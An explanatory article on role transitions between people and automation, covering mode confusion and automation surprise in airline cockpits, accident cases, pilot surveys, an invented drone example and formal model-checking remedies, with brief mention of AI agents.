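# Role transitions between humans and AI teammates: how hand-offs cause mode confusion and automation surprise

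## What a role transition is and how it can mislead people

A role transition is a change in who performs, supervises or is responsible for part of a task that a person and an automated system share. One happens when a pilot switches on the autopilot, or when a car's steering software reaches a stretch of road it cannot handle and returns control to the driver. One also happens when an AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on files, accounts or other software, stops asking before it deletes files. The hand-off is the moment control passes. Research on role transitions grew out of studies of airline pilots and now covers cars, drones and AI teammates, which are AI systems with their own role in a team's work and some freedom to act and communicate. Roles in such teams can change with the context and the task, which *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025) calls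 role fluidity.

Most role transitions do no harm, and many are the reason for having the automation. Problems start when the roles change but the person still thinks the old arrangement is in place.

### Modes, and beliefs about modes

A mode is a state of a system in which it has a particular set of behaviours, goals and responses to input. With caps lock on, for example, the same key types a capital letter instead of a lowercase one. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) uses a stricter definition, based on what a user can observe without seeing inside the machine. Two states are different modes only if the machine may later behave differently in a way that affects safety. A change to an internal variable that never affects anything outside the machine is therefore not a change of mode.

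Mode awareness is knowing which mode a system is in, what it is doing in that mode, and what will make it change modes. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, define it as a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate what automated systems do. Someone who reads the display correctly but doesn't know that the next waypoint will trigger a mode change therefore has only partial mode awareness.

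Mode confusion is a mismatch between the mode a person believes a system is in and its actual mode. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) reports a description of airline crews in which this mistaken belief leads them to make the wrong requests or responses. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the system is in another. Sarter and Woods point out that it requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine in which the same action means different things at different times. When a machine can run long sequences by itself, the error may also be a failure to act, because no action would be needed in the mode the person has in mind.

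An automation surprise occurs when a system does something its user did not expect, or fails to do something the user did expect. It happens at a specific time, which may not be true of confusion. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) places the surprise at the end of a deviation between what the crew expected and what the system did, when the crew notice something strange and the consequences may already be serious.

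A toy device from Bredereke and Lankenau shows the delay between confusion and surprise. The device has four modes, but its user knows of only three. If the user presses button A four times, the device produces the outputs x, y, z, x, as expected. If the user presses A, B, A, A, they again expect x, y, z, x, but the device produces x, y, z, z. The confusion begins at the second press, when B puts the device in the mode the user doesn't know about, but the surprise comes only at the fourth, when the output differs from what the user expected. A user who never presses B could use the device for years without confusion or surprise.

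Conversely, a person can be surprised even when their belief about the mode is right, because their expectation can lag behind that belief. *Models of Automation Surprise* quotes a pilot who said that the aircraft may turn back towards the starting point if a crew enters a new approach into the flight computer while already flying the approach. The pilot knew why this happened, but was still surprised for a fraction of a second.

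Bredereke and Lankenau turn the motto that the user must not be surprised into a condition that software can check. REQ is the machine's behaviour, and REQᴹ is the user's mental model of it. SENSE is what the user's senses pass on, and SENSEᴹ is what the user believes they pass on. The user will not be surprised as long as SENSE(REQ) is a refinement of SENSEᴹ(REQᴹ). Roughly, this means that the mental model must allow everything the user perceives the machine doing, and the machine must do everything the model requires. They define mode confusion as a violation of the same condition after removing everything irrelevant to safety from both sides.

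This definition makes mode confusion a kind of automation surprise, a mismatch between a machine and a mental model. The ordinary usage above treats the confusion as a state of mind and the surprise as a later event, which is more convenient for describing an accident. The formal definition does separate uncertainty from confusion. A user who knows they can't predict the machine's next action has a mental model that allows several outcomes, and none of them breaks the condition. The definition also assumes that the mental model does not change, which its inventors call a rather strong assumption. People rebuild their picture of a machine each time they need it, and can pick the wrong current mode while doing so.

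In *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, Mauro names two main causes of the mismatch: an inadequate mental model and inadequate information about the state of the automation. Mauro argues that no single remedy works for both. Bredereke and Lankenau list four more specific causes: a person may learn the system wrongly, simplify correct knowledge badly when concentrating on safety, miss a signal, or slip while working through a correct model.

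Being out of the loop is a different problem, because a driver may know which mode the car is in but not what the lorry ahead is doing. The phrase generally describes someone who has been monitoring rather than acting, and so is slow to understand the situation and take over. For driving, Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) proposed three more precise terms in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*. A driver in the loop physically controls the car and monitors the situation, a driver on the loop only monitors, and a driver out of the loop is not monitoring, whether or not they are physically controlling the car. Merat and colleagues treat these states as regions on a continuum.

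### Levels of automation, and who starts a change

Designers use scales called levels of automation to describe how much of a task a machine performs. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales from a ten-level scale for undersea remote control, through the levels now standard for cars, to AI agents. For agents, it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which are named after the role left to the user. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent. A consultant gives advice while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when specified risks require permission, and an observer can only watch.

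Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can therefore raise an agent's autonomy level without making it more capable, and this can change how the user controls it. A user in the collaborator role can take over the agent's work at any time, while a user in the consultant role may have no direct way to do so and must send messages or pause the agent instead. A user who has not noticed the change from collaborator to consultant may be relying on a control they no longer have.

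Some researchers object to such scales altogether, saying that the scales fix the division of labour in advance and treat people and machines as interchangeable. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports this objection along with the reply that levels can change from moment to moment and at least give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning. The reply seems fair, but a level still describes what ought to happen. Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, prefer to describe what is happening: who is steering, who is controlling the speed, and how closely the driver is watching. Two drivers using the same feature in the same car are in different states if one watches the road and the other does not. Lu and colleagues define a transition as a change from one such state to another, so a driver whose attention wanders has gone through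 a transition without touching the controls.

Transfers of control differ in who starts them, who has control afterwards, and whether the change was optional. The main concern is a transition that one party starts and that leaves the other in control. A driver who decides to take the wheel is usually ready for it, but one who has to take over because the software has reached its limits may not be. Software may be just as unprepared when it receives control from a driver who has fallen ill.

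A condition in the environment can also trigger a change. The software contains the rule for the change, but the user sees a change that nobody chose at that moment. Bredereke and Lankenau describe an experimental wheelchair that switches to obstacle avoidance when something blocks its path. A user who doesn't notice the switch leaves the joystick where it was, and the chair would then be on the wrong heading after the detour. The designers therefore made the chair steer back to its original heading. Sarter and Woods add that when several people use one system, one of them can change its mode without the others agreeing.

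Adaptive systems set their own level of automation, while adaptable systems leave the choice to the person. An adaptive system may change the level in response to a timer, a critical event, a drop in the person's performance or a physiological measurement. According to the National Academies, adaptable automation lets people prepare for a change they are about to make. But they may be too busy to make it.

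### Three triggers

A role transition can mislead a person when it allows too little time, comes with too little notice, or leaves it unclear who is acting.

In an abrupt hand-off, a person receives control before they can use it. They may have a few seconds of mode confusion before they register the hand-off signal. After that, they know who has control but still don't know the speed, the heading, or the fault that caused the hand-off.

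A silent autonomy shift is a change in what a system does, or may do, on its own that the person is not effectively told about. If the only notice is an icon changing colour in a corner nobody is watching, the shift is still silent. With AI agents, the person's mistaken belief is often about what the agent is permitted to do. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) uses the term "perceived control contract" for the boundary a person relies on when letting an agent carry on without asking again.

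Ambiguous identity means that people cannot tell whether a human or an AI acted, or on whose authority. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines one such case, in which agents work through people's own accounts. The ambiguity misleads people because they expect different things of a colleague and a program. For example, a colleague may have heard this morning's warning, and people can phone a colleague to ask.

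### An invented example: the bridge drone

In this invented example, an operator is inspecting a bridge with a drone that has an AI pilot. In the HUMAN state, the drone follows only the operator's stick. In the AI state, the AI pilot flies a stored route and the stick has no effect. Switching between these two states is traded control, in which either the human or the AI performs a function at any moment. The SHARED state is shared control, in which both act on the same function at once. The drone follows the stick, while the AI pilot adds corrections that keep it five metres from any solid object. A small icon on the operator's screen shows the state.

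| Step | What happens | True state | Operator's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator takes off and flies to the first pier. | HUMAN | HUMAN |
| 2 | Gusts pass a preset limit and the software switches on the AI pilot's corrections. The icon changes colour while the operator is watching the camera picture. | SHARED | HUMAN |
| 3 | The operator flies along the open span, far from any object. | SHARED | HUMAN |
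| 4 | The operator pushes the stick towards a crack in the pier. The drone stops five metres short. | SHARED | HUMAN, then unsure |
| 5 | The operator reads the icon. | SHARED | SHARED |
| 6 | The operator starts the AI pilot, which sets off for the next pier. | AI | AI |
| 7 | Under the deck the drone loses its satellite position. The software returns control with a single beep. | HUMAN | AI |
| 8 | Two seconds later the operator reads the icon. The drone is drifting. | HUMAN | HUMAN |
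| 9 | The operator flies clear of the deck and radios a colleague at base to take over and avoid the far bank, where people have gathered. The colleague starts the AI pilot instead. The icon gives way to the words PILOT 2, a label that covers both the colleague and the AI pilot. | AI | HUMAN (the colleague) |
| 10 | The drone follows its stored route towards the far bank. The operator does nothing. | AI | HUMAN (the colleague) |

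The silent autonomy shift at step 2 creates a gap between the mode the operator believes is active and the actual mode, and nothing reveals it until step 4. Throughout step 3 the operator is confused about the mode but not surprised, because both states produce the same flight in open air. Pushing the stick at step 4 is a mode error, though a harmless one here. The operator is then "unsure", which is safer than being unknowingly wrong, because people who know they have lost track tend to check.

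Step 7 is the abrupt hand-off. The false belief lasts two seconds, during which nobody is flying the drone. At step 8 the two columns agree again, but the operator still does not know which way the drone is facing, how fast it is drifting or why control came back. The table does not show these gaps because it lists only modes.

The ambiguous identity at step 9 leads to an error of omission. The operator sees the drone heading for the far bank and assumes that the pilot is a colleague who heard the warning and has some reason to go there. The pilot is actually an AI, and the warning, sent by radio, never reached it. A label identifying the pilot as an AI would have corrected the operator's assumption.

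### Why faults and emergencies make it worse

Engineers call a condition off-nominal when it lies outside normal operation, such as a fault, an emergency or a situation the designers did not foresee. The wind and the lost satellite signal were both off-nominal, and the confusion at step 9 arose from the recovery. Real transitions also cluster around off-nominal conditions, because designers write many of the rules that change a mode for moments when the system passes a limit, loses a sensor or triggers a protection. Sarter and Woods observe that automation that is well engineered in a narrow sense copes with routine situations, so its users meet the hard part of supervising it only when something complicates the routine.

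When an emergency causes an abrupt hand-off, workload peaks at the same time. The person has only a few seconds to deal with the fault and work out what the automation is doing about it. A change of icon that they might have noticed in a quieter period now competes with alarms, and the National Academies note that people are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and away from the centre of vision. A clearer display does not solve this by itself, because it helps only once the person is looking at it. It is probably also harder to tell who is acting, because an emergency brings in human and automated helpers who act through whatever channel is open.

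People who seldom fly, drive or do the work by hand lose the skill, and then have to use it without warning when the workload is heaviest. More reliable automation does not remove this problem and may make it worse, because users see fewer failures and have less reason to keep watching day to day.

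## How airline cockpits revealed mode confusion, 1980 to 1995

By 1980 an airliner's autopilot could hold an altitude, follow a route and land in fog, and researchers had begun to doubt that more automation always made flying safer. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) wrote that the question was now whether engineers should automate a function, no longer whether they could. They thought flight-deck automation might already have passed its optimal point, and that designers had few guidelines for judging whether it had.

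In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) made the related argument that automating an industrial plant may expand the problems with the human operator instead of removing them. A designer who automates a plant because people are unreliable still leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks usually involve handling abnormal conditions, and they are also the hardest.

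The idea of a mode error came from office computers. The psychologist Donald Norman included it in a 1981 classification of slips. In some text editors of the time, someone who thought they were typing a word could change or delete text instead. By 1990 Norman was writing about cockpits, and he argued that the problem with automation was poor feedback, not "over-automation". An autopilot can quietly compensate for a developing fault until it reaches its limits, whereas a human copilot would probably mention that the aircraft was getting hard to hold straight.

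This disagreement affects what designers should do. They should remove some automation if there is too much, but if Norman was right, they can keep it as long as they make it show more of what it is doing.

### The surprises pilots described

The studies that tested these ideas looked at the new "glass cockpit" airliners of the 1980s, in which screens replaced many of the dials and a flight management system could fly most of a route from a stored plan. Pilots of the Boeing 737-300 could instruct this system in two ways. They could type a whole flight path, including heights and speeds, into a keyboard unit and then switch on the lateral and vertical navigation modes that followed it. Or they could dial a single target, such as a heading or a height, into a separate panel and press the button for a mode that would capture and hold it. Short codes on the main attitude display showed which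 modes were active.

Wiener surveyed Boeing 757 pilots in the late 1980s. About 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20% agreed that they did not understand some of its modes and features. Sarter and Woods put the same two statements to 737-300 pilots at one airline and got similar ratings. They also asked for detailed accounts of the surprises. They approached 887 pilots, and 135 replied.

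The largest group of accounts concerned vertical navigation. In 38 of these, pilots could not picture in advance how the computer would work out a climb or descent. In one case, air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had left 31,000 in the computer. The aircraft stayed level past the point where its descent should have begun, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the crew started the descent themselves, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the calculated path.

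Another 28 accounts concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded. Most often the aircraft had been in vertical speed mode, which holds a chosen rate of climb or descent. If that rate is so steep that the airspeed leaves its target range, the system switches to level change mode, which protects the airspeed instead of the vertical rate. The aircraft could soon be climbing or descending at a rate quite different from the one the pilot had selected.

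Fifty-four of the accounts were about rejected entries rather than modes. The computer had refused something the pilot typed, usually because the airline was running three slightly different versions of the software. A rejected entry is annoying, and sometimes dangerous when time is short, but the pilot at least knows that it has failed.

Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews train for the 737-300. The crews soon learned the standard operations, but in the later sessions their mistakes and questions were about how the parts of the system affected one another. Working pilots had described much the same problems, so some time flying the line had evidently not resolved them.

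### The simulator experiment

For their experiment, Sarter and Woods built these problems into a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco that lasted about 60 minutes. Twenty airline pilots flew it one at a time in a training simulator. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits, and the other six were finishing their training. An instructor played both the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer took notes. The scenario included probes that a pilot could handle properly only by knowing what the automation was doing. Some were simulated events, and others were questions that the experimenters asked mostly during quiet parts of the flight.

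In routine work, fewer than six of the twenty pilots had any difficulty changing a route, flying a holding pattern, setting up an instrument approach or entering height restrictions. The pilots did much worse in three abnormal situations.

Just before takeoff, the experimenters asked each pilot how they would abandon it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, pushes the thrust levers forward to takeoff power. Pulling them back is not enough to abandon the takeoff, because they move forward again unless the pilot disconnects the autothrottle. At 64 knots, the autothrottle changes to a mode called throttle hold, which leaves the levers where the pilot puts them, so pulling them back is enough at 70 knots.

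Sixteen of the twenty pilots described the usual procedure (throttles back, reverse thrust, manual brakes) but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When the experimenters asked directly about this step, three of them realised they had missed it, and two more were unsure but said they would hold the levers back by hand, just in case. The other four pilots gave the right answer at once, though one of them thought the step was just standard procedure and did not know its purpose.

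The three pilots who remembered only when prompted had what Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge. They could state the fact but did not use it when they needed it. A written exam would not have caught this, and teaching them more facts in training might not have helped.

On a landing approach, one radio beam (the localizer) guides the aircraft sideways and another (the glideslope) guides it down. Once the aircraft has captured both, pilots can no longer leave approach mode by selecting another mode. One crew in the survey learned this when air traffic control suddenly told them to stop descending and turn left. They tried altitude hold and heading select, but neither would engage, so they switched off all the automatic flight systems.

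In the simulator, the experimenters asked pilots how they would leave the mode if a controller told them to change heading and altitude because of other traffic. There were three ways: press the go-around buttons, switch off the autopilot and both flight directors (the displays that show pilots how to steer), or retune a radio. Three pilots knew all three ways, three knew two, and seven knew none. The other seven gave at least one correct and one incorrect method. The most common wrong answer was to press the approach button again.

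Sarter and Woods later put the number of pilots who suggested an ineffective method at fourteen. The two figures are consistent if the seven pilots who knew no working method also suggested something, though the report doesn't state this. Either way, a pilot trying to avoid a collision has no time to test several methods.

The loss of the glideslope was the only one of the three that the experimenters simulated. At about 3,000 feet the glideslope signal failed. The glideslope indication and the steering bars vanished from the main attitude display, a warning flag appeared only on a standby instrument, and the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Some pilots looking straight at the display took several minutes to notice, though nobody timed this precisely.

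Only 54% could then explain the consequences of the failure, and 15% knew how those consequences would differ below 1,500 feet. It seems likely that only thirteen pilots answered these questions, because seven out of thirteen is 54% and two out of thirteen is 15%, while no whole number out of twenty gives 54%.

The trainees and the experienced pilots differed markedly on only three of the scenario's tasks. The clearest benefit of experience was in remembering to switch a mode on. Five of the six trainees entered a new target without activating any mode to pursue it, nine times in total. Only two of the fourteen experienced pilots made this mistake, once each. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots who made it were treating the computer like a colleague, who would understand that a new target is something to aim for.

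### How far to trust the experiment

Twenty volunteers flying one type of aircraft are a small sample, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The experiment shows that pilots had gaps in their knowledge of the automation. Because it had no comparison group in older cockpits, it does not show that they were worse off with the automation than without it.

I think the questioning is a bigger worry than the numbers.

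Two of the three main results are answers to hypothetical questions, and a pilot may do better or worse when flying than when answering questions. Sarter and Woods criticise a rival method, in which experimenters freeze the simulator and quiz the pilot, arguing that a question tells people what is relevant and so changes what they call to mind. The same objection applies to their own questions. The prompting probably made the pilots look better, since three of them remembered the autothrottle only because someone mentioned it.

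Each pilot also worked without a real partner, who might have caught some of the mistakes. The experimenters didn't videotape the sessions because they thought it would deter volunteers, so nobody can check the observer's notes against a recording. The findings are credible because the same kinds of trouble appeared in the survey, the training sessions and the simulator. The lost glideslope is the best single piece of evidence, because the pilots had to notice the loss themselves.

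### Two causes, and a new kind of error

Sarter and Woods trace the problems to faulty mental models and poor information about the automation, the same two causes that Mauro names. The displays contained the necessary data but scattered it across several screens and pages, so pilots had to find the pieces and work out what they implied.

Each cause makes the other worse. A pilot with a poor mental model doesn't know which display to check, and a display that shows little gives the pilot few chances to correct the model.

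Gaps in pilots' knowledge of the automation may not show on an ordinary day, because pilots can stick to a few familiar modes and fall back on the simpler panel when the keyboard unit becomes too much trouble. In an abandoned takeoff, they lose that choice and have no time to experiment. Some pilots didn't know they had these gaps, including one who said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

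Wiener called the general pattern "clumsy automation," meaning automation that helps most when there is little to do and adds work when there is already too much.

Unlike a text editor, a flight management system can change mode without any action from its user, either because the aircraft has reached a target height or because a protection limit has taken effect. A pilot can therefore make a mode error by doing nothing.

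Pilots can also cause a mode change indirectly, because the effect of a knob depends on the aircraft's state when they turn it. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, add that crews generally discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the mode displays, for example when the aircraft flies through the height at which it should have levelled off.

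### Four flights

On 14 February 1990 an Indian Airlines Airbus A320 hit the ground short of the runway at Bangalore, killing 92 of the 146 people on board. It had been in open descent, a mode in which the engines idle and the aircraft keeps up its speed by pitching down. According to Sarter and Woods, a crew could enter this mode in three ways: two involved pulling a knob, and the third was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off within 200 feet of its previous target. They infer that the pilot did the third without realising how close the aircraft was to that target, and so didn't expect or look for a change of mode. By their account, the crew discovered the mode ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

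The Indian court of inquiry could not identify why open descent had engaged, but thought it likely that a pilot had meant to set a descent rate of 700 feet a minute and had turned the neighbouring knob, setting an altitude of 700 feet. This fits the other explanation quite well, since the wrong knob would account for the lower altitude and the 200-foot rule for its effect. The explanations differ mainly on what happened next. The court blamed the pilots for not pushing the thrust levers forward even though they knew which mode they were in. If so, mode confusion may have started the accident, but the pilots failed to prevent the crash because they were slow to respond to a mode they had recognised.

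On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 descending towards Strasbourg airport flew into a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The A320 had a single control for setting the descent, either as a vertical speed or as an angle, depending on the mode. An entry of 33 in vertical speed mode meant 3,300 feet a minute, while 3.3 in angle mode meant 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 feet a minute at approach speed. The aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet a minute, and the crew may have intended a 3.3-degree descent without realising they were in vertical speed mode.

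The French commission of inquiry did not establish with certainty why the descent was so steep. It considered confusion between the two modes rather probable, but allowed that the crew might have selected the wrong value. It also did not rule out a fault in the control unit, though it considered this highly unlikely. The commission noted that the crew had been busy correcting their course and preparing to land, and had missed several other signs that the descent was too steep.

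In the other two cases, the autopilot counteracted the pilots' control inputs. On 11 February 1991, an Interflug Airbus A310 with 109 people on board was making an automatic approach to Moscow when the controller told the crew to go around because the runway was occupied. The crew selected go-around mode and the aircraft began to climb. The captain thought the climb was too steep and pushed the control column forward, believing that this would disengage the autopilot, but it did not do so in go-around mode. The autopilot countered the push by moving the stabiliser, the large adjustable surface on the tail, in the nose-up direction.

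When the aircraft reached the selected altitude, the continued push finally disconnected the autopilot, but the crew didn't notice. They now had manual control of an aircraft with its tail set for a steep climb and its engines at high power. It climbed almost vertically, stalled and dived four times in about six minutes before the pilots regained control. Everyone survived. The German investigators found no technical fault and blamed a breakdown in the interaction between crew and automation.

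A very similar conflict between crew and autopilot killed 264 of the 271 people on a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 at Nagoya on 26 April 1994. The first officer was flying the approach by hand and accidentally triggered go-around mode. The captain noticed and told the first officer to disengage it, but it stayed on. The crew then engaged the autopilot, which commanded a climb while the first officer pushed the nose down to land. As at Moscow, the autopilot moved the stabiliser towards nose-up. The autopilot was off by the time the captain took over, but the stabiliser was still close to its nose-up limit. With the engines at high power, the aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed.

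Nagoya does not fit neatly into a simple definition of mode confusion, because the crew correctly identified the mode. They did not know how to get out of it or what the autopilot would do if they pushed against it. The seven pilots in the simulator who knew no way to leave approach mode were in much the same position.

The Japanese investigators criticised the crew's actions and Airbus's unclear description of the system in the flight manual. Before the accident, Airbus had offered a modification that made the autopilot disconnect when a pilot pushed hard on the control column in go-around mode, but the airline had not yet installed it on this aircraft. A Nagoya court later held the airline liable and cleared Airbus.

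Many such accidents led to arguments about blame. Woods and Sarter report that designers would say the system had "performed as designed" and blame erratic human behaviour, while critics blamed over-automation. Woods and Sarter reject both explanations and describe these events as breakdowns in coordination between people and machines. That seems right for Moscow and Nagoya, where pilot and autopilot were pushing in opposite directions. It is harder to establish for Strasbourg, because the explanation depends on what the two pilots believed, and both died.

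### How often pilots report it now

Accidents like these are rare, so they are little help in estimating how often pilots lose track of the automation on ordinary flights. Researchers have tried to find out through two surveys.

Albano, Fregnani and Andrade (2022) surveyed 145 pilots for *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*. The pilots picked approach (36%), go-around (23%) and descent (22%) as the phases most prone to confusion. Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise*, an online news summary, cites the survey for the claim that pilots experience two mode confusions a year, but wrongly credits the survey to Joris Field of the National Aerospace Library. It also names approach and landing as the most dangerous phases, although only 5% of the pilots picked landing as the most prone to confusion.

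Albano and colleagues modelled their questions on a Dutch survey of 200 pilots that de Boer and Hurts (2017) first reported in *Automation surprise*. *Models of Automation Surprise* gives further results from the same pilots.

| | Dutch survey | Brazilian survey (June 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 200 | 145, of whom 81% flew the Boeing 737 |
| Event | Automation surprise | Mode confusion |
| Average per pilot per year | About 3 | 2.01 ± 0.40 |
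| Pilot noticed it unaided | 89% | 81% |
| More serious outcomes | Undesired aircraft state in under 10% of cases | Unstable approach and go-around in about 8% of answers |

The Dutch figure ought to be higher, since pilots can be surprised without being mistaken about the mode. The questionnaire used a broad question, asking pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" Given that difference, the two surveys agree fairly well. A pilot who has three surprises a year, about one in ten of which leads to an undesired state, has an event worth reporting roughly every three years.

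Individual pilots' reports varied widely around the averages. A third of the Brazilian pilots reported no mode confusion in their last year of flying, while one reported more than twenty cases. Both surveys relied on volunteers, recruited largely through pilots' associations and other professional channels, and pilots who had experienced mode confusion may have been more likely to reply. The Brazilian survey also took place during the pandemic, when many pilots were flying less than usual, which could have lowered its count.

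The surveys agree less about causes. In Brazil, the top causes were high workload and a lack of situation or mode awareness. In the Netherlands, 63% of pilots who described a surprise attributed it partly to a system malfunction. Because aircraft systems are so reliable, *Models of Automation Surprise* treats these answers as a sign that the pilots had not understood the system. That may well be true, but it substitutes the researchers' explanation for the pilots' own.

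Vertical navigation remains the main source of mode confusion, as it was in Sarter and Woods's research thirty years earlier. In Brazil, 89% of pilots named the combination of vertical path and speed as the part of flying most prone to it, and the three modes that had most often surprised them were all versions of vertical navigation.

Both counts are probably too low, because a pilot can report only the confusion that they eventually noticed.

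## Aviation's remedies: formal checks, better signals and consent, 1993 to 2010

Sarter and Woods ended their 1993 report with five remedies for mode errors: fewer modes, different training, better feedback, "forcing functions" that stop a mistaken action, and a rule that every change needs consent. They saw difficulties with all five, and thought researchers had barely begun the work needed to give designers practical advice.

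Fewer modes would give pilots fewer chances to be in the wrong one, but manufacturers have reasons to keep adding modes. Customers want different things from the same aircraft, and the most precise or economical way to fly varies with the circumstances.

Training would have to teach pilots facts they lack, help them use knowledge they have but fail to apply ("inert knowledge"), and cover situations that any one pilot seldom meets. Airlines would therefore have to keep paying to maintain knowledge that their pilots rarely need.

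Better feedback would show the current mode, warn of conditions that could change it, and help pilots notice their own mistakes. Sarter and Woods suggested a display of past instructions and predicted behaviour, though such predictions depend on future events. They also suggested announcing mode changes by sound or touch, because pilots are often busy looking at other things.

A forcing function prevents someone from carrying on until they have corrected a problem. A simple one ignores an impossible command, while a more elaborate one asks what the person was trying to do and helps them do it. But a mode error is usually a valid command, so to catch it the machine would have to infer the pilot's intention and take account of the wider situation. Otherwise it would have to question almost every action, often interrupting at a bad moment.

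Under a consent rule, every member of the team, human or machine, would have to agree to an input before it took effect. This would keep the crew aware of each change, but it would also add to each person's workload, which automation and teamwork are meant to reduce.

### Attempts to simplify

The number of modes grew anyway. Rosenkrans quotes Boeing researchers who estimated in 2004 that a typical airliner had about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes. Victor Riley, a human factors consultant writing in Aviation Today, describes a study that found 289 rules for changing between vertical modes on the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 airliner. The pilots' training material documented fewer than half of them.

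To reduce the number of modes, some airlines simply prohibited their pilots from using certain ones. Boeing was more ambitious and designed an autopilot interface from scratch, with only seven modes for the whole flight, including taxiing. Its displays showed what the aircraft was doing, such as climbing or turning left, so that pilots did not have to memorise the rules behind each mode. Pilots could ask directly for an "early" or "emergency" descent, and every control had a single function.

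At Honeywell, Riley led a team that tried to remove modes altogether. Pilots built commands in the same form as a controller's instructions, such as crossing a named point above a given height. Ten pilots planned and changed a route with this system and with a modern graphical planning tool. All of them finished in about half the time with the command language, and they needed only about 15 minutes of training. The system did well on ease of use, but the test measured how fast pilots could enter a route, and a pilot who does that quickly can still lose track of what the aircraft is doing with it. Both designs were also for future cockpits, and airlines already had thousands of aircraft with the old design.

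### Checking the autopilot against the pilot's beliefs

If a cockpit must have many modes, designers can at least look for confusing combinations before pilots encounter them. Simulator trials reveal some, but a test pilot can fly only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of events. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) proposed having a computer check every sequence.

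The method uses state machines, which list the states something can be in and the rules for moving between them. The analyst writes one for the autopilot and another for what a pilot plausibly believes about it. A program then runs the two together through every possible sequence of inputs and stops when they don't match. Engineers already used this technique, called model checking, to find faults in computer hardware and communication protocols. Bredereke and Lankenau's later definition of mode confusion uses a similar comparison.

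Rushby's example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. The researcher Everett Palmer reported five cases in which an aircraft deviated from its assigned altitude. In one, a crew abandoned a landing and levelled off at 2,100 feet, and a controller then cleared them to climb to 5,000 feet.

The autopilot's pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs. In vertical speed mode the autopilot holds a chosen rate of climb, and in airspeed mode it climbs at whatever rate keeps the chosen speed. Altitude capture is a separate setting. If a pilot has armed it, the aircraft stops climbing at the selected altitude. Otherwise, it keeps climbing.

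Near the selected altitude, the autopilot automatically enters a third pitch mode, called level-off mode here (labeled ALT CAP in the cockpit). In this mode, it flies a smooth curve up to the altitude and then switches to altitude hold. When the autopilot enters level-off mode, it disarms altitude capture, because the capture is already under way.

The captain set 5,000 feet, which armed capture, and began climbing in vertical speed mode at about 2,000 feet a minute. Passing 4,000 feet, the captain pressed the button for airspeed mode. Three seconds later, the autopilot entered level-off mode and disarmed capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute, which put the autopilot back in vertical speed mode with no limit to the climb. As the aircraft went through 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and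 intervened. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet as a voice warning sounded.

The captain's explanation was wrong, because capture had armed and the autopilot had then disarmed it. *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event* breaks the episode into steps, in which the pilot looks at the altimeter, the climb rate and the mode display, and then reaches for the wheel. The mode changed during that reach. Nobody can read a new mode and stop a hand movement in a tenth of a second, so a brighter display would probably not have helped.

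Rushby's model of this autopilot has two variables, the pitch mode and whether capture is armed. The model of the pilot has one, whether the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the selected altitude. In this simplified model, pressing the capture button turns the expectation on or off, and otherwise it ends only when the aircraft reaches that altitude. The pilot's model leaves out level-off mode, which need not be a fault, since a good mental model omits details that make no difference to the user.

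The two models agree as long as this condition holds:

pilot expects the aircraft to stop = (capture is armed) or (pitch mode is level-off)

The program found a sequence of three events that breaks it.

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Pilot expects a stop? | Models agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
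| Aircraft nears the selected altitude | Level-off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | No |

The third row is the dangerous one, even though the models still match there. Only level-off mode now limits the climb, and the pilot can cancel it with an action that was harmless a few seconds earlier. The search took 0.24 seconds on a late-1990s desktop computer.

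Palmer had already seen this fault happen, so the method was more useful when Rushby tried to repair the design. Palmer and the computer scientist Nancy Leveson had studied the same case by hand and suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude and entered altitude hold. Rushby made that change, ran the search again and found a new mismatch. If a pilot armed capture and then pressed the altitude hold button during the climb, the repaired autopilot would disarm capture while the pilot still expected it to be armed.

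Rushby therefore let altitude hold suspend capture without disarming it. The next search found that a pilot who pressed the capture button again during the level-off would expect this to cancel the capture, but the aircraft would continue it. The original design had a version of this problem too. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the button during the level-off, and the program found no disagreement in any of the seven states it could reach.

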